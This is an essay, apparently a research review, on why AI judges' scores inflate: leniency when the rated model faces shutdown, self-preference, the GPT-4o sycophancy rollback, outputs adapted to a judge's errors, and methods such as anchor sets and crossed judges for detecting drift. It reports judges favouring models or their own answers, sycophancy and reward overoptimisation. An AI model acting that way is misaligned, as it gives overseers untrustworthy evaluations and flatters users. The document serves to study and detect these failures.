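The effect was weaker on borderline answers from WildGuard, another set of adversarial requests, where the average drop was 1.3 percentage points, compared with 5.9 on HarmBench. On ordinary questions, where a refusal is unhelpful but hardly dangerous, DeepSeek-V3 judged refusals more harshly when low scores led to shutdown, calling 66% of them unsafe, up from 55% under the neutral prompt.

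Gupta and colleagues found that "unsafe" verdicts fell by 3.0 points for retraining, 2.6 for shutdown and 3.0 for wide release, averaged over both sets of harmful requests and all types of answer. They had expected the threat of shutdown to produce the most leniency and the prospect of wide release to make judges stricter, since an unsafe model could then reach millions of people.

The result for wide release is easier to explain if the judge favours the AI it is rating, because missing a release is also a loss for that AI. But in the reflected-cost model, a rater becomes more lenient as the harm grows, so shutdown should have had a larger effect than retraining, and the experiment shows no sign of that.

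Unlike the neutral prompt, each longer prompt contains a prominent notice about a safety programme, an audit or a deployment decision. Gupta and colleagues didn't test an equally prominent notice that mentioned no consequences, so part of the shift may come from the extra text.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of these texts for signs that the model had considered the consequences, and found none. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. But the search may not have worked as intended. A count of zero is surprising because the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which one would expect to see occasionally in texts about dangerous chemicals.

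The experiment is fair evidence that mentioning consequences can shift an AI judge's verdicts. It doesn't test whether a judge bears part of the harm, because the consequences affected only the rated model.

### Judges with a stake in the score

For a judge in training, the closest equivalent to personal harm is a lower reward. If developers rewarded a judge whenever whoever produced the graded work liked its verdict, harsh scores would lower its reward, much as they hurt an employer who gives them. Meta-Rewarding instead rewarded gradings that seemed accurate.

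A prompted judge has its most obvious stake when it rates its own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing who had written them. To measure self-preference, the researchers compared the rank an answer got from its own author with the average rank it got from the other seven judges:

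$$D = \bar r_{\text{others}} - r_{\text{author}}.$$

If the others place an answer fourth on average and its author places it second, $D$ is 2. A better answer doesn't by itself raise $D$, because the author and the others rank the same answer.

| Judge | Places by which it ranks its own answers higher than others do | Extra points it gives its own answers, on a scale from 0 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
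| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The scores show this pattern less consistently because some judges are stricter overall. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, scored its own answers lower than the other judges did but still ranked them more than two places higher. These differences in strictness cancel out when averaged over all eight judges, and judges scored their own answers about 0.17 points higher than the other judges did.

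When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges who had written each answer, on 200 of the questions, self-preference shrank slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. It should have grown if the judges were protecting themselves. The researchers think the judges respond to style, formatting or ways of reasoning that they share with the answer. This could happen even if rating honestly did a judge no harm, since a model that has learned to write a certain kind of answer may also have learned to rate it highly.

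*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports stronger self-preference when a judge recognises an output as its own, especially in programming. Recognition may not be the cause, because the outputs a model recognises may be the most typical of its style, which it would rate highest anyway.

Some apparent self-preference is ordinary error. A judge that answers a question wrongly may also fail to notice the mistake when it scores the answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, checked for this by measuring how often a judge preferred its own inferior answer to a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

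They applied this control to four earlier studies. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference those studies had measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

The control also reversed the pattern for model size in one test. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the smallest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own inferior answers about 50% of the time, and the largest tested did so 22% of the time. After the control, the smallest showed no self-preference, while the largest still showed a self-preference of 12 percentage points. The larger model made fewer mistakes as a judge, but more than half of its mistakes about its own answers were specific to those answers.

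Ansari and colleagues didn't use this control, so their figure of 1.22 places may include errors that a judge shares with its own answer. Also, doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so nobody could yet say how often the author's higher ranking was correct.

Even the self-preference that remains after the control fits the human explanation poorly. Employers were lenient towards workers in general, whereas a self-preferring judge favours one author's work. Self-preference also would not by itself make scores rise over time.

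### Leniency without a cost

AI judges can be lenient without any apparent reason to spare anyone. Most of the judges that Jain and colleagues tested were lenient towards invalid comments on student programs, although rejecting those comments would have had no known bad consequences for the judges.

Gupta and colleagues speculate that the cause may lie in how developers train chatbots. People often prefer agreeable answers, so a model trained on their preferences may become agreeable in general and accept doubtful work when it acts as a judge. Researchers could test this by having a model grade the same answers before and after its preference training.

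General agreeableness can't fully explain inflated scores from AI judges, because some AI judges score more harshly than people do, for instance on essays by learners of English. An agreeable judge should have scored those essays generously too, unless going along with a strict-sounding rubric also counts as agreeableness.

Another possibility is that models learned leniency from inflated human reviews. Their training text includes reviews from websites where five stars are normal, and a model that imitates them would tend to give high scores. The scores at ICLR, a conference whose reviews are public, give some reason to doubt this hypothesis. GPT-5 and other models scored its papers well above the human average, and imitating ICLR reviewers would have produced lower scores. However, the models may have learned more from other kinds of reviews.

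An AI judge could be lenient from the start because it was trained to be agreeable or trained on inflated reviews. Neither would explain why a judge became more lenient over time if the model hadn't changed, since both would affect its standard only during training.

### How a judge could learn the going rate

New employers could learn the current standard from candidates' profiles, but a judge with fixed weights can learn it only from its prompt, including any stored memories or search results placed there.

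Ratings and opinions in a prompt can influence an AI judge. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a low earlier score usually lowered the new one. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes "bandwagon bias" among its 12 biases, a tendency to prefer an answer because the prompt says that most people do. But neither effect requires the judge to treat a low score as more harmful when others receive high ones.

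If AI judges inflate ratings for the same reason as the employers, they should give the same piece of work more stars in a market where most workers have 4.8 stars than in one where most have 3.7. The difference should grow if the prompt adds that workers with below-average ratings lose their jobs. Gupta and colleagues varied the consequences and Kapetanovic and colleagues varied the earlier scores, but neither experiment varied both.

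A judge can also learn a new standard through retraining, as in the Meta-Rewarding experiment. Earlier ratings helped set the later standard, as they did in the labour market, but no worker's income depended on the ratings.

The same could happen more slowly across the industry. If lenient AI reviews fill the web and later models learn from them, each generation of judges could start out more lenient than the last. Ratings would then inflate without any reluctance to cause harm. This is only a possibility so far, and developers could interrupt it by training new judges on stricter labels.

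### Human labels with and without a level

People's changing standards can also reach a reward model through its labels, depending on what those labels record. Pairwise choices carry no absolute level.

Rankings have no absolute level either, so in the experiment by Ansari and colleagues, the average rank of the eight answers is always 4.5, however generous the judges are. The scores do have an absolute level, and the weakest answers, from Qwen 3.8 27B, still earned about 66% of the available points despite an average rank of 6.99 out of 8.

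A reward model trained on thumbs-up or star ratings can also learn how generous users are. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 70% of answers one year and to 80% of equally good answers the next. A model trained to predict the chance of a thumbs-up from the second year's ratings will score the same answers about 10 percentage points higher, on average, than one trained on the first year's. Raising all scores equally makes little difference during training, but it matters if developers compare averages from different years or accept every answer above a fixed score.

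Thumbs-up data can cause a more serious problem by favouring the wrong answers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A few days earlier, it had said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

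OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the full release, who seemed to like it. Its other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway.

The model's answers had changed in a way that won users' immediate approval. Nothing suggests that users had lowered their standards, so this doesn't appear to have been rating inflation. It resembles reward overoptimisation, although OpenAI had also changed the scorer by adding the new reward. Because thumbs-up ratings were part of both the training and the user trial, the trial was poorly suited to revealing problems with those ratings.

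OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no reward scores, so the share of the problem that came from thumbs-up data is unknown. The episode supports the idea that rewarding approval can make a model more agreeable, but it doesn't show whether a more agreeable model is also a more lenient judge.

### AI agents that rate each other

AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, could meet more of the four premises than a judge that scores one answer at a time. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *PROVE* that approval can become easier to get as agents check each other's work over many rounds.

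Three recent market simulations are poorly suited to detecting inflation among AI raters because their designs leave little or no room for a public rating standard to become more lenient. Simulated markets could otherwise help, since researchers can record the true quality of everything sold.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o plays both buyers and sellers. A seller may advertise a low-quality product as high-quality, and the buyer learns the true quality after paying. A thumbs-up means the product was at least as good as advertised, and a thumbs-down means it was worse. Because there are only two levels of quality and each rating has a stated rule, a rising share of thumbs-up would most likely mean that sellers had become more honest.

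In another market, by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, a formula takes the place of the raters. A merchant's reputation $r$ lies between 0 and 1, and the merchant sees it as a rating of $5r$ stars. After each round it becomes

$$r_{t+1} = r_t + \rho\,(1-r_t) - P,$$

where $\rho$ is the speed of recovery and $P$ is a penalty for complaints above the number that honest merchants would expect. If $\rho$ were 0.1, a merchant with three stars and no penalty would have 3.2 stars after one round and about 3.4 after two. Ratings can therefore rise steadily in this market, but only because the formula forgives past complaints at a fixed rate.

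In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents trade for 16 rounds, with four experts selling treatments to four customers. In the version with reputation, each customer could recognise an expert from earlier rounds but couldn't see how that expert had treated others. There were no public ratings, so a dissatisfied customer could avoid an expert but couldn't damage the expert's reputation with other customers.

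An experiment that copied the labour platform more closely would have AI employers rate work from one to five stars, show them others' ratings and keep the quality of the work constant. Researchers could then vary whether a low rating loses the worker future jobs and whether the worker can rate the employer in return. If ratings rose only when low scores had such consequences, that would be good evidence that AI raters can inflate ratings for the same reason people do.

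## How to tell better work from higher scores

Suppose a company's writing assistant averaged 6.0 out of 10 last year and averages 7.5 now. The company has since trained a new version of the assistant and switched to a newer AI judge. The two averages don't show how much of the rise comes from each change. The company can find out if it kept last year's outputs and can still run last year's judge.

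### Crossing judges with outputs

Both judges score both sets of outputs, which answer the same questions. The results might look like this:

| | Old outputs | New outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old judge | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| New judge | 6.8 | 7.5 |

The old outputs gain 0.8 points although nobody has changed them, so this part comes from the judge. Under the old judge, the new outputs score 0.9 higher than the old ones, so this part comes from the outputs. The two parts add up to 1.7, which is 0.2 more than the actual rise. With $s_0$ and $s_1$ for the old and new judge and $x_0$ and $x_1$ for the old and new outputs, the full split is

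$$\underbrace{s_1(x_0)-s_0(x_0)}_{\text{judge: }0.8}+\underbrace{s_0(x_1)-s_0(x_0)}_{\text{outputs: }0.9}+\underbrace{\big[s_1(x_1)-s_0(x_1)\big]-\big[s_1(x_0)-s_0(x_0)\big]}_{\text{interaction: }-0.2}=1.5.$$

The interaction is negative because the new judge scores the old outputs 0.8 points higher than the old judge does, but the new outputs only 0.6 points higher. Perhaps the new outputs are too close to the top of the scale to gain as much, or the new judge is lenient mainly towards weak work. It may also give less credit for something the old judge overrated. There is no single correct way to divide the interaction between judge and outputs, so the company could fairly attribute 0.6 to 0.8 points to the judge and 0.7 to 0.9 to the outputs.

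Real interactions can be much larger. When *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* replaced Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 as a judge of research proposals, scores fell by 0.80 standard deviations for the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and rose by 0.43 for the highest-rated third. If a team's proposals had improved from weak to strong in the meantime, measuring the effect of the switch only on the old proposals would have given the wrong sign for the new ones.

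Running the same judge twice also shows how much its results vary when nothing has changed. After the Mistral-Small replacement, turnover among top-ranked proposals was 59%, only 14 percentage points above the average when a single version scored everything again.

If the vendor has withdrawn the old judge, the company can't get the 6.9. It can still compare the saved average of 6.0 with the new judge's averages of 6.8 for the old outputs and 7.5 for the new ones. The change of judge then accounts for 0.8 points of the increase, and the change in outputs accounts for 0.7 points as measured by the new judge.

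### Checking the outputs from outside

Rating inflation can't explain the 0.9-point rise under the old judge, because that judge hasn't changed, but reward overoptimisation can, especially if the company trained the assistant on the old judge's scores. The new judge also prefers the new outputs, but this is weak reassurance, since Zhou found that models from other companies accepted many of the same convincing errors.

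The company therefore needs a measure of quality that played no part in the training. For mathematics problems, this can be a hidden answer key, as in Zhou's experiments. For a writing assistant, it will usually be scores from human graders. They should grade old and new outputs in the same weeks, in random order and without dates, so that any change in their standards affects both sets equally.

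If human marks vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, marking 100 outputs from each year gives the difference between the averages a standard error of

$$1.5\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{100}}\approx 0.21.$$

A real gain of 0.9 would be obvious in this sample, but the company could easily miss a gain of 0.3.

Suppose the judge's average rises by 0.9 and the human average by 0.4. The gap could reflect a difference in scale rather than overoptimisation, because the same improvement may raise human scores less than the judge's. The old outputs can provide a conversion rate. If old outputs that the judge scored one point higher tended to get half a point more from people, a judge gain of 0.9 predicts a human gain of 0.45, which is close to 0.4. Noise in the judge's individual scores makes this conversion rate too low, so the prediction is probably too low as well. Filippas and colleagues used similar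 reasoning when they predicted star ratings from written reviews.

### Anchor sets for a running product

A team with a public chatbot can't repeat the full comparison every day, but it may need to know quickly whether the chatbot or the judge has changed. In Li's method, the team first sets aside, for example, 200 human-marked answers as anchors. After every five live answers, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor, and the team records the gap between this score and the human mark.

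Since the anchors and their human marks are fixed, a lasting shift in the average gap between the judge's scores and those marks must come from the judge's model, instructions or settings. The judge doesn't have to agree with people at the start, because the method only measures changes from the initial gap.

To decide when the gap has moved too far, Li uses a kind of bet. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the judge has become more generous. Each anchor score multiplies the stake by

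$$1+\lambda\,(g-g_0),$$

where $g$ is the latest gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $g_0$ is the average gap at the start and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Li runs one such bet for each scoring criterion and another in the opposite direction. With five criteria, that makes ten bets, so an alarm at 100 keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 10%, however often the team looks. If a changed judge made the stake grow by 5% per anchor, the alarm would come after 95 anchors, or 475 live answers.

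A separate monitor raises an alarm when the judge's scores for live answers fall. Under Li's rule, the team attributes the problem to the chatbot if the anchor alarm still hasn't gone off after a set number of further answers. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within that waiting period, the team attributes the problem to the judge, even if the chatbot has become worse too, because it can't trust a quality alarm that relies on a judge known to have changed.

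### How well the anchors work

Li tested this on about 1,500 chatbot answers and about 1,500 summaries by changing the judge in two ways. One was to switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is slightly more generous. The other was to give Gemini 3.1 Pro stricter instructions to keep the top mark for flawless work and choose the lower mark when torn. The stricter instructions lowered scores by as much as 0.15 for the chatbot answers and 0.23 for the summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1.

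Each simulated run had 1,200 items, with the change after the first 300. The table shows the results with 200 anchors, one scored after every five items, and a waiting period of 300 items:

| | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More generous judge, correctly blamed | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Median delay | 498 items | 555 items |
| Stricter judge, correctly blamed | 57 of 60 runs | 60 of 60 runs |
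| Median delay | 370 items | 205 items |

Fewer anchors work much less well. With only 50 anchors, and one scored after every 20 items, Li detected the more generous judge in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Sparse anchors can also lead to the wrong conclusion. When Li simulated a much stricter judge and used a short waiting period, the quality alarm usually sounded long before the anchor alarm, and the rule attributed the lower scores to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs on the chatbot answers.

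A common alternative is to test the average gap over a recent window after every new score, at the usual 5% significance level. On streams where nothing changed, this gave false alarms in 75% of runs for chatbot answers and 67% for summaries. The 5% risk applies to a single test, so 27 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 75% of the time. Li's method gave false alarms in about 3% of runs.

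Anchors are particularly useful for detecting rating inflation because the quality alarm responds only to falling scores, so a more generous judge doesn't trigger it. A more generous judge can even hide a real decline. If the answers get 0.05 points worse while the judge starts scoring the same work 0.05 points higher, the daily average stays flat, but the anchor scores rise.

Li's anchors are less likely to detect a change in the judge that affects only one topic, because the method pools all topics. The human marks can also become outdated. If people now expect more of a good summary, a judge that still agrees with the old marks is applying an old standard. The team can check for this by having people mark some of the anchors again.

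### When the outputs change and the judge doesn't

Anchor scores can stay the same while a judge becomes unreliable on live answers. If the chatbot starts adding footnotes that the judge overrates, anchors without footnotes won't reveal the error.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use "judge drift" to mean that a judge comes to agree less with people, even though the judge hasn't changed. They used shopping-chatbot conversations that people had marked from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The judge scored 500 turns in sequence, and the mix of cases changed abruptly after turn 214. In some runs the judge kept its original instructions, while in others a program repeatedly rewrote them so that the judge's scores would match the human marks seen so far.

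When GPT-5.4-nano judged using instructions rewritten by one of the methods, its typical error rose from 0.37 points just before the cases changed to 0.66 just after. In another type of stream, it rose from 0.36 to 1.10. The reported percentages imply that the original instructions had errors of about 0.6 on the new cases in both types of stream, which is better than the rewritten ones did. A judge fitted closely to earlier outputs can therefore score newer ones poorly.

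The judge could also become less accurate with the original instructions. Its error rose from about 0.5 to 0.8 in the third type of stream, though it fell in the other two, presumably because the new cases were easier to score with those instructions. These figures measure only the size of the errors, so they don't show whether the judge became more generous or stricter.

Further rewriting reduced the error again, to 0.52 and 0.44 in the first two cases. But every rewrite creates a new judge, whose scores may not be comparable with earlier ones. A team that wants both an accurate judge and a consistent record needs two sets of items. Rescoring old anchors shows whether the judge has changed, and scoring a fresh sample of current outputs with human marks shows whether the judge still agrees with people.

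### Reusing a correction on another model

A team that knows a judge's error rates can correct its pass rate. If the judge accepts a share $t$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, and its overall pass rate is $p$, the true share of right answers is

$$g=\frac{p-f}{t-f}.$$

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers ($t = 0.9$) and 40% of wrong ones ($f = 0.4$). A pass rate of 70% then implies that 60% of the answers are right. A new model is right only 50% of the time, but its mistakes are more convincing and the judge accepts 60% of them. The pass rate rises to 75%, which the old correction converts to an accuracy of 70%. Accuracy appears to have risen by ten percentage points, although it fell by ten. The correction divides by $t-f$, which is 0.5 here, so it magnifies any error in the assumed rates, and it magnifies them more as the judge gets closer to guessing.

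Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this reversal on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
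| True difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |

The judges could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. For its answers, $t-f$ was 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly identified which model was ahead, but put the lead at 13 to 15 points. When a judge is this poor, even a better correction doesn't give a trustworthy estimate of the lead.

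The relationship between two judges' scores on one model's answers sometimes holds for other models or prompts, and a small sample can test whether it does. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used one model's answers to learn how to predict the scores of a stronger judge, GPT-5, from those of a cheap one. They then compared the predicted and actual GPT-5 scores for other models or prompts. The predictions were right on average for a copy of the original model, a more expensive model and a different prompt. For a model instructed to be unhelpful, the actual scores were 0.31 lower than predicted. GPT-5 also makes errors, so a team would need human marks or known answers instead for an outside check of quality.

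### Do the scores still separate good from bad work?

An average says nothing about whether the judge can still distinguish between outputs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* checks this with a set of 48 anchors that includes 12 sound and 12 flawed research proposals. Separation is the difference between the average scores of these two groups, in standard deviations:

| Replacement | Change in average anchor score (standard deviations) | Separation before | Separation after |
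| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | +0.31 | 1.88 | 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | −0.30 | 1.00 | 3.92 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | +0.65 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | −0.45 | 3.52 | 3.11 |
| DeepSeek flash → pro | +0.42 | 1.78 | 2.12 |

Average scores rose with both the new Qwen and Mistral judges. The Qwen judge's scores separated the flawed proposals from the rest better than before, while the Mistral judge's scores hardly separated them at all. The Mistral judge still wrote specific comments on each proposal and, when asked only to list defects, found more in the flawed ones, but its scores no longer reflected those differences.

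The table gives some evidence against a steady rise in scores from one generation of judges to the next, since three replacements raised the average and two lowered it. But five replacements are too few to settle the matter. Gemma's change was also small enough to be chance on a larger set of proposals, and DeepSeek's replacement was from a different tier of model.

The study proposes that teams test a new judge with about 200 calls before adopting it. If more than half of the scores have the same value, or separation is below 0.30, the team shouldn't use the judge. If the order of the items changes more than it does between two runs of the same version, the team should score the old items again or keep the old judge. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, the team can adjust the new ones.

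Raising or lowering all the scores together can't correct how they rank the proposals. For Qwen and Gemma, a linear conversion from old to new scores accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals gained or lost.

### Comparing outputs in pairs

If a judge chooses between an old and a new output for the same question, its overall generosity cancels out. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that pairwise comparison also tends to agree better with human preferences than scoring each output separately.

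Comparing two outputs directly doesn't cancel errors that favour one of them. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This changed which answer an AI judge preferred in about 35% of cases when it compared the two directly, but in only 9% when it scored each separately from 1 to 7.

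Some of that robustness may come from a scale too coarse to register small differences. But Tripathi and colleagues also tested answers that followed their instructions equally well but differed in style. Judges gave both answers the same score in 85 to 93% of cases, yet declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of direct comparisons. Yagubyan similarly found that two judges' separate scores did not differ significantly between two sets of answers, but the same judges still picked winners when they compared the answers in pairs.

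Self-preference doesn't cancel out either. *UDA* (2025) reports that on a set of difficult requests, some models overrated their own answers by as much as 90% compared with other judges' ratings, while others underrated theirs by as much as 38%. An assistant trained to write more like the judge could win more comparisons without improving.

### Chess ratings and an outside yardstick

Chess players have long argued about rating inflation, although their ratings come entirely from pairwise results. In the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points. Players who do better than expected gain rating points, and those who do worse lose them. Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so a 2500 rating in 1976 may not reflect the same strength as a 2500 rating in 2009. In the 1970s only two players had ratings above 2700, whereas by the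 2000s there were usually thirty or more, either because the best players had improved or because ratings had inflated.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, tested whether chess ratings had inflated by judging players' moves instead of their results. They took games between players with nearly equal ratings from three periods and had a strong chess program, Rybka 3, evaluate up to 50 possible moves in each position. If ratings had inflated, players rated 2500 in the later games should have chosen worse moves than players with the same rating in the 1970s.

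The researchers fitted a model of how often players at each rating choose inferior moves. If the program considers move $i$ worse than the best move by $\delta_i$ pawns (after an adjustment for positions where one side is ahead), the model gives it the probability

$$p_i=p_0^{\,1/y_i},\qquad y_i=e^{-(\delta_i/s)^c},$$

where $p_0$ is the probability of the best move. The smaller $s$ is, the better the player distinguishes between good and slightly inferior moves. The other parameter, $c$, describes how consistently the player avoids bad moves, and the researchers held it fixed at each rating. For example, take $c=0.5$ and a best move with a 50% chance of being chosen. A move that is 0.09 pawns worse then has a 15% chance if $s$ is 0.09 and a 24% chance if $s$ is 0.17.

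These are the values of $s$ for the four ratings with enough games in all three periods:

| Rating | 1976–1979 | 1991–1994 | 2006–2009 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2600 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.089 |
| 2500 | 0.091 | 0.092 | 0.093 |
| 2400 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.100 |
| 2300 | 0.116 | 0.117 | 0.111 |

Chess players with the same rating chose moves of nearly the same quality in all three periods. Regan and Haworth conclude that there was "little or no" inflation and, if anything, some deflation. If they are right, the higher ratings at the top mostly reflect better players.

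The table doesn't rule out small changes. If we compare them with the steps between neighbouring ratings, the differences between periods could be worth up to about 50 rating points, in the direction of inflation at 2500 and 2600 and of deflation at 2300 and 2400. The study gives no margins of error for these differences. Later players may also have prepared some of their moves with chess programs, which would make their own play look better than it was. Regan and Haworth left out the first eight moves of each game, but preparation can go further than that.

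Lower chess ratings later turned out to have a different problem. Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, a report for the international chess federation FIDE, found that players with a 200-point advantage scored only 68% in recent games instead of the expected 76%. Between ratings of 1000 and 2000, real differences in strength were about 60% as large as the published ratings implied. Sonas attributes this mainly to new players who enter with ratings that are too low and then take points from established players. The established players then become underrated and take points from others.

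This doesn't contradict the 2011 result, which compares players rated 2300 to 2600. In *Interview with Ken Regan* (Krunic, 2024), Regan says games between players rated above 2000 are relatively free of the distortion. In March 2024 FIDE raised the ratings of about 350,000 players below 2000, according to *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players* on Chess.com. Each player gained $0.4\times(2000-\text{rating})$ points, so a player rated 1500 gained 200.

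Newcomers could shift chess ratings without any judge changing a standard. The chess program could test for inflation because it evaluated moves without using the ratings, and the same version evaluated all three periods. Automatic tests allow a similar check of AI-written programs.

### Which test detects which cause

The table shows the expected result of each test if higher scores have only one cause. Better work and overoptimisation give the same result in every test except the outside check.

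| Cause of the higher average | An unchanged judge scores old and new outputs | The current judge scores the anchors again | One judge compares old and new outputs in pairs | People or known answers check old and new outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better work | New outputs score higher | No change | New outputs win more often | New outputs are better |
| A judge with lower standards | Same scores | Scores rise | About even | No difference |
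| More lenient judges in the mix | Same scores from each judge | The average rises, but each judge's own scores don't | About even | No difference |
| A judge that sees earlier scores | Same scores without the history | No change without the history | About even without the history | No difference |
| Outputs adapted to the judge's errors | New outputs score higher | No change | New outputs win more often | New outputs are no better, or worse |
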